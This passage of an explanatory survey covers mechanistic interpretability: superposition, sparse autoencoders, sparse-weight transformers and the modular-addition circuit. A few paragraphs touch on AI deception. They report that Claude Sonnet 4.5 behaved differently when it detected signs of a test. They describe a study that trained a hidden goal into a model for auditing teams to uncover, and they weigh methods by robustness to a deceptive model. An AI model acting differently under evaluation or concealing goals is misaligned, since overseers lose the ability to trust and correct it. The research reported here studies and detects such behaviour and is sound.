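| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that resembled brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether past activity in one region helps to predict another (Granger causality) | Some correct links, but none from the accumulator to the registers in *Pitfall* | The accumulator, which holds results, does affect the registers |
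| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

The removal experiment is the easiest to misread. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but they implement simple functions such as addition. A researcher might have mistaken one of them for a *Donkey Kong* transistor. A list of the games that fail without a given transistor is unlikely to generalize to other games.

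Jonas and Kording list several reasons for caution. They used the methods naively, and a brain differs from a processor in many ways. The simulator was too slow to run the games for a useful length of time. Removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as adding two numbers.

People who study transformers can often arrange something like this. For instance, the random sequences on which Elhage and colleagues tested induction heads left little for the model to do except copy. In another respect, the chip was the easier case, because a small team of engineers built it from modules. A short, layered description of the chip was therefore certain to exist, whereas gradient descent doesn't guarantee one for a trained model. The study is strong evidence that complete data and standard analyses can fail to produce understanding, and that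 this isn't always the reader's fault, because people who could make little of the transistor data can understand the chip from a textbook. But it doesn't show that anyone could write such a textbook for a large language model.

### Same outputs, different steps

Without a known correct explanation to compare against, researchers need another way to recognise a good one. Jonas and Kording describe a test inspired by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who thought that understanding a system meant being able to fix it. By this test, someone understands a part if they can describe its inputs, its outputs and how it turns one into the other accurately enough that an artificial part could replace it.

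A replacement could pass this test and still work differently inside. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's, meaning that the values it predicts at each layer are close to the model's activations there over a given set of inputs.

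Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, one at a time, and someone explains it with the formula n(n + 1)/2. For n = 100, both give 5,050. The formula is behaviourally faithful for every n, but not explanatorily faithful, because the program never multiplies anything. If someone adds 1 to the running total halfway through, the program returns 5,051. The formula has no running total to change, so it can't predict the effect. The formula is the better tool for predicting ordinary outputs, but working out the effect of a change inside the program requires the actual steps.

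In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) doubt that layers are the right units for this comparison, since the same computation can take more or fewer layers. They divide the model into parts that need not follow the layers. The explanation of each part must be detailed enough for a reader to reconstruct what the part does, within an agreed margin of error. This rules out descriptions that fit every part, such as "a mathematical function".

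The full record of the arithmetic is perfectly faithful in both senses, but it is not yet an explanation. Faithfulness therefore can't be the only criterion, and the obvious one to add is length.

### Measuring an explanation by its length

A statistical principle called minimum description length provides a way to combine the two criteria. To send someone a set of data, you can first send a rule that roughly predicts it and then a list of corrections. The best rule is the one for which the two messages together take the fewest bits. Gauderis and colleagues apply this to explanations of a model. In words, their formula is

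L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation)

where L is a length in bits. The first term on the right is the complexity of the explanation. The last term is the length of the corrections needed to recover the model's exact behaviour from the explanation. It measures faithfulness, and a smaller value means a more faithful explanation.

Suppose a neuron is on for about half the tokens in a text of 1,000. Listing its state at each token takes 1,000 bits. A researcher notices that it is nearly always on inside quotation marks and off elsewhere, with 20 exceptions. If stating this rule takes 100 bits and a more elaborate rule without exceptions takes 400 (both figures are invented), the totals are:

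| Explanation | Length of rule | Length of corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| On inside quotation marks | 100 | 138 | 238 |
| Elaborate rule | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The 138 bits in the second row are the cost of specifying which 20 of the 1,000 tokens are exceptions.

Gauderis and colleagues fix the largest acceptable error and then look for the shortest explanation that stays within it, rather than choosing the explanation with the lowest total. They do this because researchers have a neural network's exact function and can measure how far an explanation departs from it. In ordinary statistics, nobody knows how much of the data is noise, so adding the two terms is a sensible compromise. A researcher who can accept 20 exceptions should choose the simple rule, while one who can accept none should choose the elaborate rule despite its higher total.

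Short explanations can still be unreadable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a compressed zip file is shorter than the original document but not obviously easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add up the lengths of three descriptions: what the parts are, how they are connected, and what each part means in human terms. They prove that the shortest version of the explanation is no longer than this total.

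Simplifying one aspect of an explanation can complicate another. Splitting a model into smaller parts makes each part simpler but leaves more connections to describe. In the path expansion of an attention-only model, for example, each path is simple, but there can be trillions of them. A more compact division could have parts that mean nothing to people. By Gauderis and colleagues' criterion, such a division improves the explanation only if the saving in parts and connections is at least as large as the extra difficulty of interpreting the parts.

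The formula does not guarantee that a short, faithful and readable explanation exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the belief that one exists Explanatory Optimism. Its weaker form is the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of systems like these. This would be false if models relied heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability research depends on the conjecture, but they offer no argument for it and invite others to prove or refute it.

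Gauderis and colleagues use the conjecture to justify compressing a model first and interpreting it afterwards. They hope that the regularities a model uses to solve a task are often the ones people use to understand it. Their theorems do not assume this, but if it is wrong for some model, the search for a simpler, readable version of that model will fail.

Even if the conjecture is true, a "short" explanation could be very long. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the length of an explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights. A length equal to the number of weights raised to the power 0.9 would satisfy this condition, but for Mistral Small 4, which has 119 billion weights, it would still be about 9 billion. Computer scientists have also proved some limits on how short such descriptions can be.

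### Explaining the training instead of the weights

If the trained weights don't compress well, a description of how the network was built and trained might be shorter. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording suggested this in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). Fewer than 100 lines of code can specify a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They argue that people will find such a network much easier to understand through its architecture, training objective and data than through its trained weights, and they suspect that the same is true of brains.

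For a language model, the code is short, but the training text is far too long for anyone to read. The recipe can help explain why a model has an ability at all. Barez and colleagues cite work by Razeghi and colleagues, who found that models' success at numerical reasoning depended strongly on how often the relevant terms appeared in the training data. That finding helps predict which sums a model will get wrong. But the recipe doesn't show how the finished model computes a particular sum, or what would happen if someone switched off one of its heads. To find that out from the recipe alone, a person would have to carry out the training.

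### How much explanation is enough?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers cannot rule out deception or a drive for power in systems whose workings they do not understand. He wanted something like a brain scan that could find such problems before release, and he wanted it to exist before models became overwhelmingly capable. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, which is ambitious but requires less than explaining everything a model does.

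According to Barez and colleagues, Leo Gao argues that ambitious interpretability should aim to reverse-engineer the whole model, because a partial account could leave out a hidden failure or a deceptive process. Gao proposes to measure progress with tests that start loose and become stricter. One test is whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is supposed to explain. He accepts that current tools fall far short of the goal.

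Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in late 2025 that researchers should stop treating complete understanding as a requirement, partly because existing methods recovered so little of a model. Their pragmatic programme is to choose a task on today's models that resembles a future safety problem, then use whatever works, including methods that don't involve looking inside the model. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. Its researchers suppressed this awareness by adding a vector to the activations, which let them see how the model behaved without it even though they did not need to know how it recognised tests. In another study, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked several teams, who had not been told the goal, to find it using different techniques.

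Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt the whole project of mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They see large models as complex systems, like brains or the weather, and think it may be impossible to condense one enough for a person to understand. They recommend studying broad patterns in the activations instead of building up from small components.

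Williams and colleagues reject the related charge that mechanistic research is "reductionist". Biologists describe mechanisms in cells, organs and ecosystems, and none of these levels is more real than the others. A researcher who studies broad patterns of activation may therefore also be looking for mechanisms. This answers the charge well, but it doesn't address the worry about length, since a high-level account of a large model might also be too long or leave out something important.

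Pragmatic and ambitious researchers disagree more about which claims they need to support than about any particular experiment. A partial account of a model can be enough to show that an intervention reduces a bad behaviour on a set of tests. Showing that a model has no hidden goal requires an account of nearly all of the model, because the claim covers everything the model might do. Barez and colleagues consider the ambitious approach the most suitable for this kind of guarantee, although they note that its results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings.

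They place the two programmes among six research orientations and rate each of them. The ratings are judgements, not measurements:

| Orientation | Aim | Scalability | Robustness to a deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Useful safety interventions without full understanding | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | A complete causal account | Low | High |
| Developmental | A theory of how abilities and mechanisms form in training | Low | Unknown |
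| Across time | Predicting and controlling behaviour through training | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | High | Low |
| Automated | Discovery by software, including other models | Medium | Low |

The developmental and across-time orientations resemble Lillicrap and Kording's suggestion, but they follow the model's internals during training as well as its data and objective. Introspective methods are easy to use because a user only has to ask the model a question. The answer may be fluent but have little to do with the computation, so Barez and colleagues recommend checking it by experiment. If a model attributes an output to a certain fact, for example, researchers can replace that fact in the activations and see whether the output changes.

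Automation can extend the analysis to millions of features, but Barez and colleagues warn that people may find the results hard to inspect. A list of one million features, each with a 20-word description, would take more than 1,300 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and the reader would still not know how the features work together.

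## Why do the model's parts not correspond to single concepts?

A short, readable explanation of a transformer would be much easier to write if each part did one job that a person could name. The neurons in the MLPs are the obvious candidates for such parts. If one neuron were active only for Korean text and another only inside quotation marks, researchers could label them all and then see how they connect.

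A few neurons respond to a single concept, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites). Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Someone who had seen it respond only to Korean might label it a Korean neuron and miss the other things it responds to.

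### Storing more features than there are dimensions

The main explanation for polysemantic neurons comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They use the term "feature" for a property of the input that the model represents internally, but admit that it is hard to define precisely, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features and "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two, although all three are functions of the input. Their working definition is a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a large enough network, which they concede is slightly circular.

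Real networks may have many more useful features than neurons. Superposition would let them store the extra features, at the price of some interference. To find out when training produces it, Elhage and colleagues built a model small enough to understand completely. It compresses n features into a vector with only m entries, then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The input x lists how active each feature is. Each entry is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Column i of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i. The vector b holds one adjustable constant, or bias, for each feature, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average of

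L = I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

When a model has two dimensions for five features of varying importance, the number it stores depends on how rarely the features are active. If all five are usually active, the model stores only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. If each feature is inactive 80 per cent of the time, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stores all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

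In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle, so it is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. Suppose that only feature 1 is active, with the value 1, and that the biases are zero:

| Feature | Correct value | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
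| 2 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

ReLU removes the two large errors because they are negative, which reduces the total squared error from 1.5 to 0.19. A purely linear model has no ReLU to remove such errors, and Elhage and colleagues show that it never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

A negative bias can remove the remaining errors too. If the squared length of each direction grows to 1.45 and every bias is −0.45, feature 1 comes out as 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours as 0.31 × 1.45 − 0.45 = 0. But this shrinks weaker signals, so a feature with the value 0.5 comes out as 0.28. Training produced a milder version of this adjustment.

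The pentagon works badly when several features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1 and the biases are zero, each comes out as 0.19, while feature 2, which is absent, comes out as 0.62. Whether the arrangement is worth having therefore depends on how often this happens. The next table compares it with storing two features perfectly and always guessing the average for the other three. To keep the sums simple, the features are equally important and either off or fully on:

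| Chance that each feature is on | Average error, pentagon | Average error, two features stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 5% | 0.060 | 0.143 |
| 50% | 1.18 | 0.75 |

If each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, an active feature coincides with another only about 4 per cent of the time, so these overlaps hardly affect the average error. Many features of language are also rare. Elhage and colleagues point out, for example, that most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King.

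They also trained larger versions, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the features settled into opposite pairs, with each pair sharing one dimension. At other levels of sparsity, they formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The researchers found this geometry almost "too elegant to be true" and suspect that part of it is specific to the toy model. A follow-up, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), also gives all features equal importance. It describes an intermediate regime in which the model drops some features but still stores more than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap.

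### Why large vectors have so much room

Five features fit only awkwardly in two dimensions. But real models have vectors with thousands of entries, and the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of entries.

To see why, take vectors with d entries, each of them +1/√d or −1/√d at random, so that every vector has length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of d terms, each +1/d or −1/d with equal probability. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves a typical overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.016 when d is 4,096. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of an overlap larger than ε, in either direction, at no more than 2e^(−ε²d/2). Among N vectors there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair at all overlaps by more than ε is below

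N² e^(−ε²d/2)

If this number is no greater than 1, at least one set of N vectors has no such pair, so N can be as large as e^(ε²d/4). Doubling d squares this value. If overlaps of up to 0.1 are allowed, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions for d = 4,096 and about 780 million for d = 8,192.

Sparsity matters as much in a large model as in the pentagon, because a model with room for this many directions can't necessarily use them all at once. If k features with random directions are active together, their overlaps with another direction add up to a typical error of √(k/d). With 4,096 dimensions, this error is about 0.1 for 40 active features and 0.5 for 1,000.

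### From directions to neurons

The toy model's hidden vector has no neurons in the strict sense. Applying the same rotation to all its directions would leave every output unchanged, so its individual entries are not special. The residual stream is similar. In an MLP, by contrast, the non-linear function acts on one entry at a time, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons during training.

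Elhage and colleagues tested this by adding a ReLU to the hidden vector, with ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron stored one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic. When each feature was active at most 4 per cent of the time, every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if each feature has its own pair, each neuron helps represent four features. The activity of a single neuron is then not enough to identify the active feature, but the pattern across all five is. Later layers can use this pattern because they take input from many neurons at once.

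Networks can also calculate with features that are in superposition. Computing the absolute value of a number takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. Small networks learned to do this for several features at once, using neurons that the features shared. Elhage and colleagues conjecture that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. Researchers try to recover those features with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

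This doesn't prove that superposition makes the neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model respond to both Korean and HTTP requests. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear" what carries over from their toy model to real networks. The toy model's features are also built in, whereas there is no agreed list of the features in a language model.

Neurons may also be more useful than this account suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features that sparse autoencoders find, and they trace circuits directly through neurons. Sparsity here means how few units a description needs, so a circuit could involve few neurons and still be hard to read if each one does something unrelated in other texts.

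### Features that are not single directions

Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. The residual stream activations for the seven days lay in order around a circle. When the researchers moved an activation to another day's place on the circle, the model's answer tended to change to match.

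A circle suits this task. If Monday is at 0 degrees, each day is about 51 degrees further on, so adding two days is a rotation of 103 degrees, and Sunday is next to Monday. Numbering the days from 1 to 7 along one direction would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. But a point on a circle takes two numbers, such as roughly (0.62, 0.78) for Tuesday, and neither represents a day by itself. Someone looking only for single directions might find seven, one for each day, and miss the order that the model uses to calculate.

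### Work that several layers share

A concept can also lack a single location because different layers contribute to it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found an example in a small OpenAI model trained to be unusually easy to interpret. The model writes Python code and has to track how deeply lists are nested. One entry of its residual stream represents this depth, and two consecutive attention layers write to that entry with very similar patterns.

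To find out what the extra contribution was for, the researchers replaced it with zero, which raised the model's average loss by 0.004 per token. Replacing it with a rescaled copy of the earlier layer's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007, so the later layer seems mostly to amplify the earlier one. Gao and colleagues consider this redundancy harmless and merge the two in their description, but they warn that careless merging could hide superposition.

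Tools for following computation across layers can introduce errors. A cross-layer transcoder, for example, replaces a model's MLPs with features that can each write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a test on a small logical network whose true workings were known. The transcoder could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, so a reader would have learned the wrong algorithm even though the outputs still matched.

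### Components that compensate for one another

Researchers often test what a part does by removing it (ablating it) and seeing what changes. This works poorly if other parts compensate, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind called self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*. They removed attention layers one at a time from a language model with 7 billion weights while it recalled facts. Often a later layer then contributed more to the correct answer than before. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables activations during training, so dropout could not explain the effect.

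Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes and found the same effect on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, sometimes overshot, and varied greatly between prompts. One of the two causes they identified is the final normalisation. Removing a head tends to shrink the final vector, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains, as in the earlier toy model with *red* and *blue*.

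The other cause is that some neurons normally cancel part of an earlier component's effect. Suppose a head adds 2 to a token's logit and a later neuron, responding to this, subtracts 1. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 1, and a researcher relying on ablation would credit the head with only half of its contribution. The name "self-repair" is slightly misleading, because the network is computing the same function on an unusual input. It cannot detect damage, and the neuron was not designed as a backup.

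### Are features directions at all?

Superposition as described here assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, activations can be broken down into features that make sense independently, and each feature corresponds to a direction. If features 1 and 2 have strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The features can be complicated functions of the text, as long as the step from features to activations is linear.

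Early evidence that models represent concepts as directions came from word embeddings. Mikolov and colleagues found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", although the usual version of this test is easier to pass because it excludes the three input words as answers. Interventions provide stronger evidence. For instance, adding a single vector suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, which would be surprising if that awareness had no direction. The architecture also gives a reason to expect directions. A neuron begins by taking a dot product, so it can pick out a feature in one step if the feature is a direction. Reading a feature stored in some other form would take several layers.

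Whether a representation counts as linear depends partly on which features a researcher looks for. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could recover the colour of the piece on each square from the activations with a non-linear method, but a linear one did badly, which suggested that the representation was not linear. Because the model has to predict moves for both players, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, looked for "belongs to the player whose turn it is" instead of "black". They found a direction for this feature and could change the model's predictions by pushing activations along it.

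This episode should make people slower to announce counterexamples, but it also shows that no experiment can refute the hypothesis if researchers can always choose new features after a failure.

The weekday circle contradicts the strict version, in which every feature is a single direction. It fits a looser version, in which a feature may occupy a plane or another small group of dimensions but still adds to the other features. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found a case that is harder to accommodate in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained small recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to repeat a sequence. The smallest networks distinguished positions by storing each position's token at a different magnitude, rather than in its own set of directions. Larger networks learned linear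 representations for the same task, and none of the networks were transformers.

The hypothesis is therefore best seen as a good approximation with known exceptions, and nobody has measured how much of a large transformer those exceptions make up. Barez and colleagues list the hypothesis among the core hypotheses of their field, whereas *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) formally defines features as directions in activation space. That definition is convenient, but it assumes the hypothesis is true, which experiments should test. Whether it is true also matters for deciding which simpler algorithms a network can be said to implement.

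### Training a transformer with mostly zero weights

These obstacles could all come from what the model computes or from how training happens to encode that computation in the weights. The toy models show that the encoding matters to some extent. Rotating the hidden vector changes every weight without changing any output, and *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that weight decay, a common training setting that penalises large weights, changes how much superposition a toy model has. But a model with two dimensions cannot store five features without overlap, however it is trained.

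Gao and colleagues tried this on real transformers. They used wide models in which most weights had to be zero, so that each neuron could read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the proportion of nonzero weights during training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only a quarter of the activations at most points in the network. The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens.

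For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task at a fixed level of accuracy. It learned which parts of the model to switch off, and held each of those at its average value. The circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same general loss. The circuits were also necessary, since removing one while leaving the rest of the model alone badly damaged performance on the task.

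One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has nine connections. In the earliest MLP, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so at the end of the string the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type into the prediction.

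The circuit for nested lists let the researchers predict a mistake. An attention head estimates the depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all preceding text. One bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, but one in a hundred gives only 0.01, so a very long list should look less deeply nested than it is. The full model did fail on such lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. A record of the arithmetic does not answer what-if questions like how the model would handle a much longer list.

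Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect to train a leading model this way. In a forum comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team says that having to train a special model is a downside, but one they accept because the circuits are so clean.

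To learn about an ordinary, dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it. At every layer, "bridges" convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. In one test, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" entry to the value for a single mark. When they translated this change into the dense model, its probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

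Another approach is to train a finished dense model further so that its attention becomes sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares the resulting model with the original GPT-2 on two tasks. The important heads and connections overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. The extra training had reorganised the computation into simpler paths while keeping performance similar. This is good evidence that dense training makes the computation behind some behaviours needlessly complicated. It also means that understanding the sparse model does not guarantee understanding the dense one.

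### Do the small circuits describe the sparse models?

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeats the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

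Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsense task, in which the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had never learned this rule. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 parts that followed it with more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 parts for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Switching off the right combination of parts can evidently create a circuit that the full model does not use.

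Some circuits for real tasks had the same problem. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. The pruning program used only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori ran the program 100 times, and 77 runs produced circuits that reached the required accuracy. Many of these circuits used only this shortcut, which gives the wrong answer when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent in those cases, so it must have been using another method.

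Normalisation is part of the reason. A small circuit writes only a little towards the right answer, but the final division scales it up. When Drori fixed the divisors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. Drori also switched parts off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori concedes that averages may have been more faithful. The findings are stronger evidence against this way of extracting circuits than against sparse training itself.

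Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid circuits and tasks altogether. They set one MLP weight to zero, record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule that picks out those places. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25 per cent. It may cover no more than half of the text, which excludes rules that apply almost everywhere. The table gives the share of non-zero weights with a rule that passed on new text:

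| Model | One new sample of text | Reliably, over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture and training text, so the difference between them is probably due to sparsity. Sparse training helps, but even in the best model, 85 per cent of the non-zero weights have no reliable short rule. Some of those weights hardly affect the output, and about a quarter of the sparse models' more influential weights do have such a rule. These rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

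For closing a string or counting brackets, much of the difficulty seems to come from how ordinary training implements the function, because a sparse model with similar general ability can do the same task with far fewer connections. No such comparison exists for harder behaviour, because nobody has trained a sparse model capable of it. Even in the small sparse models, some concepts remained spread over several neurons that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that wider models might fix this, or that a little superposition might be so useful that training will always produce it. They also accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits, in which case a different training method would not be enough.

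## How much of a large model can current methods account for?

The most complete explanation of a trained transformer is of one that does only modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this model in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Its sums wrap around at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so 100 + 20 = 7.

The model has one layer, four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and roughly 226,000 weights. It reads two numbers, each from 0 to 112, and an equals sign, so it has only 12,769 possible inputs. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of these inputs and could test any claim about it on all 12,769.

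### Addition as rotation

The model adds numbers by going round a circle, as a clock hand does. Its embedding represents each number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

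For every possible answer c, the last matrices turn the angle back by wc. This gives c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, so the right answer scores highest.

A single frequency would leave almost no margin, because the right answer would score 1 and some wrong answer would always score 0.998. The model therefore adds up the scores for five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6, since no wrong answer scores high at all five.

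Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the weights and then tested it by changing the model. The map from MLP neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in one frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing the ten directions made the model worse than uniform guessing. Keeping only the key frequencies in the logits lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the part the explanation omits was mostly noise.

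The explanation also cleared up a puzzle about training called grokking, in which models like this one first memorise their training examples and then, thousands of steps later, suddenly start to answer new questions correctly. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the model relied on the five frequencies and showed that the circular method had been developing steadily for about 8,000 steps before the jump, while the test scores showed no change.

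Later work limits how far the result extends. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies other mathematical operations, points out that the Fourier method is specific to modular addition. Even for addition, the task alone doesn't determine the algorithm, because models without attention can learn to add in ways that don't use these identities, according to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024).

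Multiplication seemed for a while to have no such tidy explanation, because models trained on it appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the wrong choice of coordinates, which can make a simple mechanism look messy. With 7 in place of 113, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 once multiples of 7 are removed. For example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴. Multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁷. This equals 3 after removing multiples of 7, and so does 6 × 4 = 24. When each number is represented by its exponent, the model again uses only a few frequencies, and it multiplies by adding on a circle.

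### Learning a dictionary of features

Sines and cosines were a natural guess for how a model would represent modular arithmetic, because the numbers wrap around like points on a circle. Nobody has a comparable guess for everything a language model represents, and if the model stores its features in superposition, researchers can't find them by examining individual neurons either.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a list of candidate features from the activations. It is a second, much simpler network, trained after the language model and separate from it. Given an activation vector x, it computes a strength for each of N features, where N is usually much larger than the number of entries in x, and then tries to rebuild x:

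f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The list f contains the strengths, and column i of the matrix D is the direction of feature i, which has length 1. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses, so that the SAE uses few features at a time.

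The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows why the second term is necessary. If x is exactly the direction of feature 1, the SAE can rebuild it with zero error using either that feature at strength 1 or the two neighbouring features at strength 1.62 each. The second term is λ for the single feature and 3.24λ for the pair, so training favours the single feature.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. When only feature 1 is active, the loss is (1 − f₁)² + λf₁, which is smallest at f₁ = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the SAE gives a strength of 0.9 instead of 1. Some newer versions avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features and setting the rest to zero.

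Once the SAE is trained, researchers label each feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest. According to Barez and colleagues, this had worked on models with billions of weights by mid-2024. An SAE describes what an activation contains at one place in the model, but it doesn't show how the model produced that activation or what later layers do with it.

### From features to computing steps

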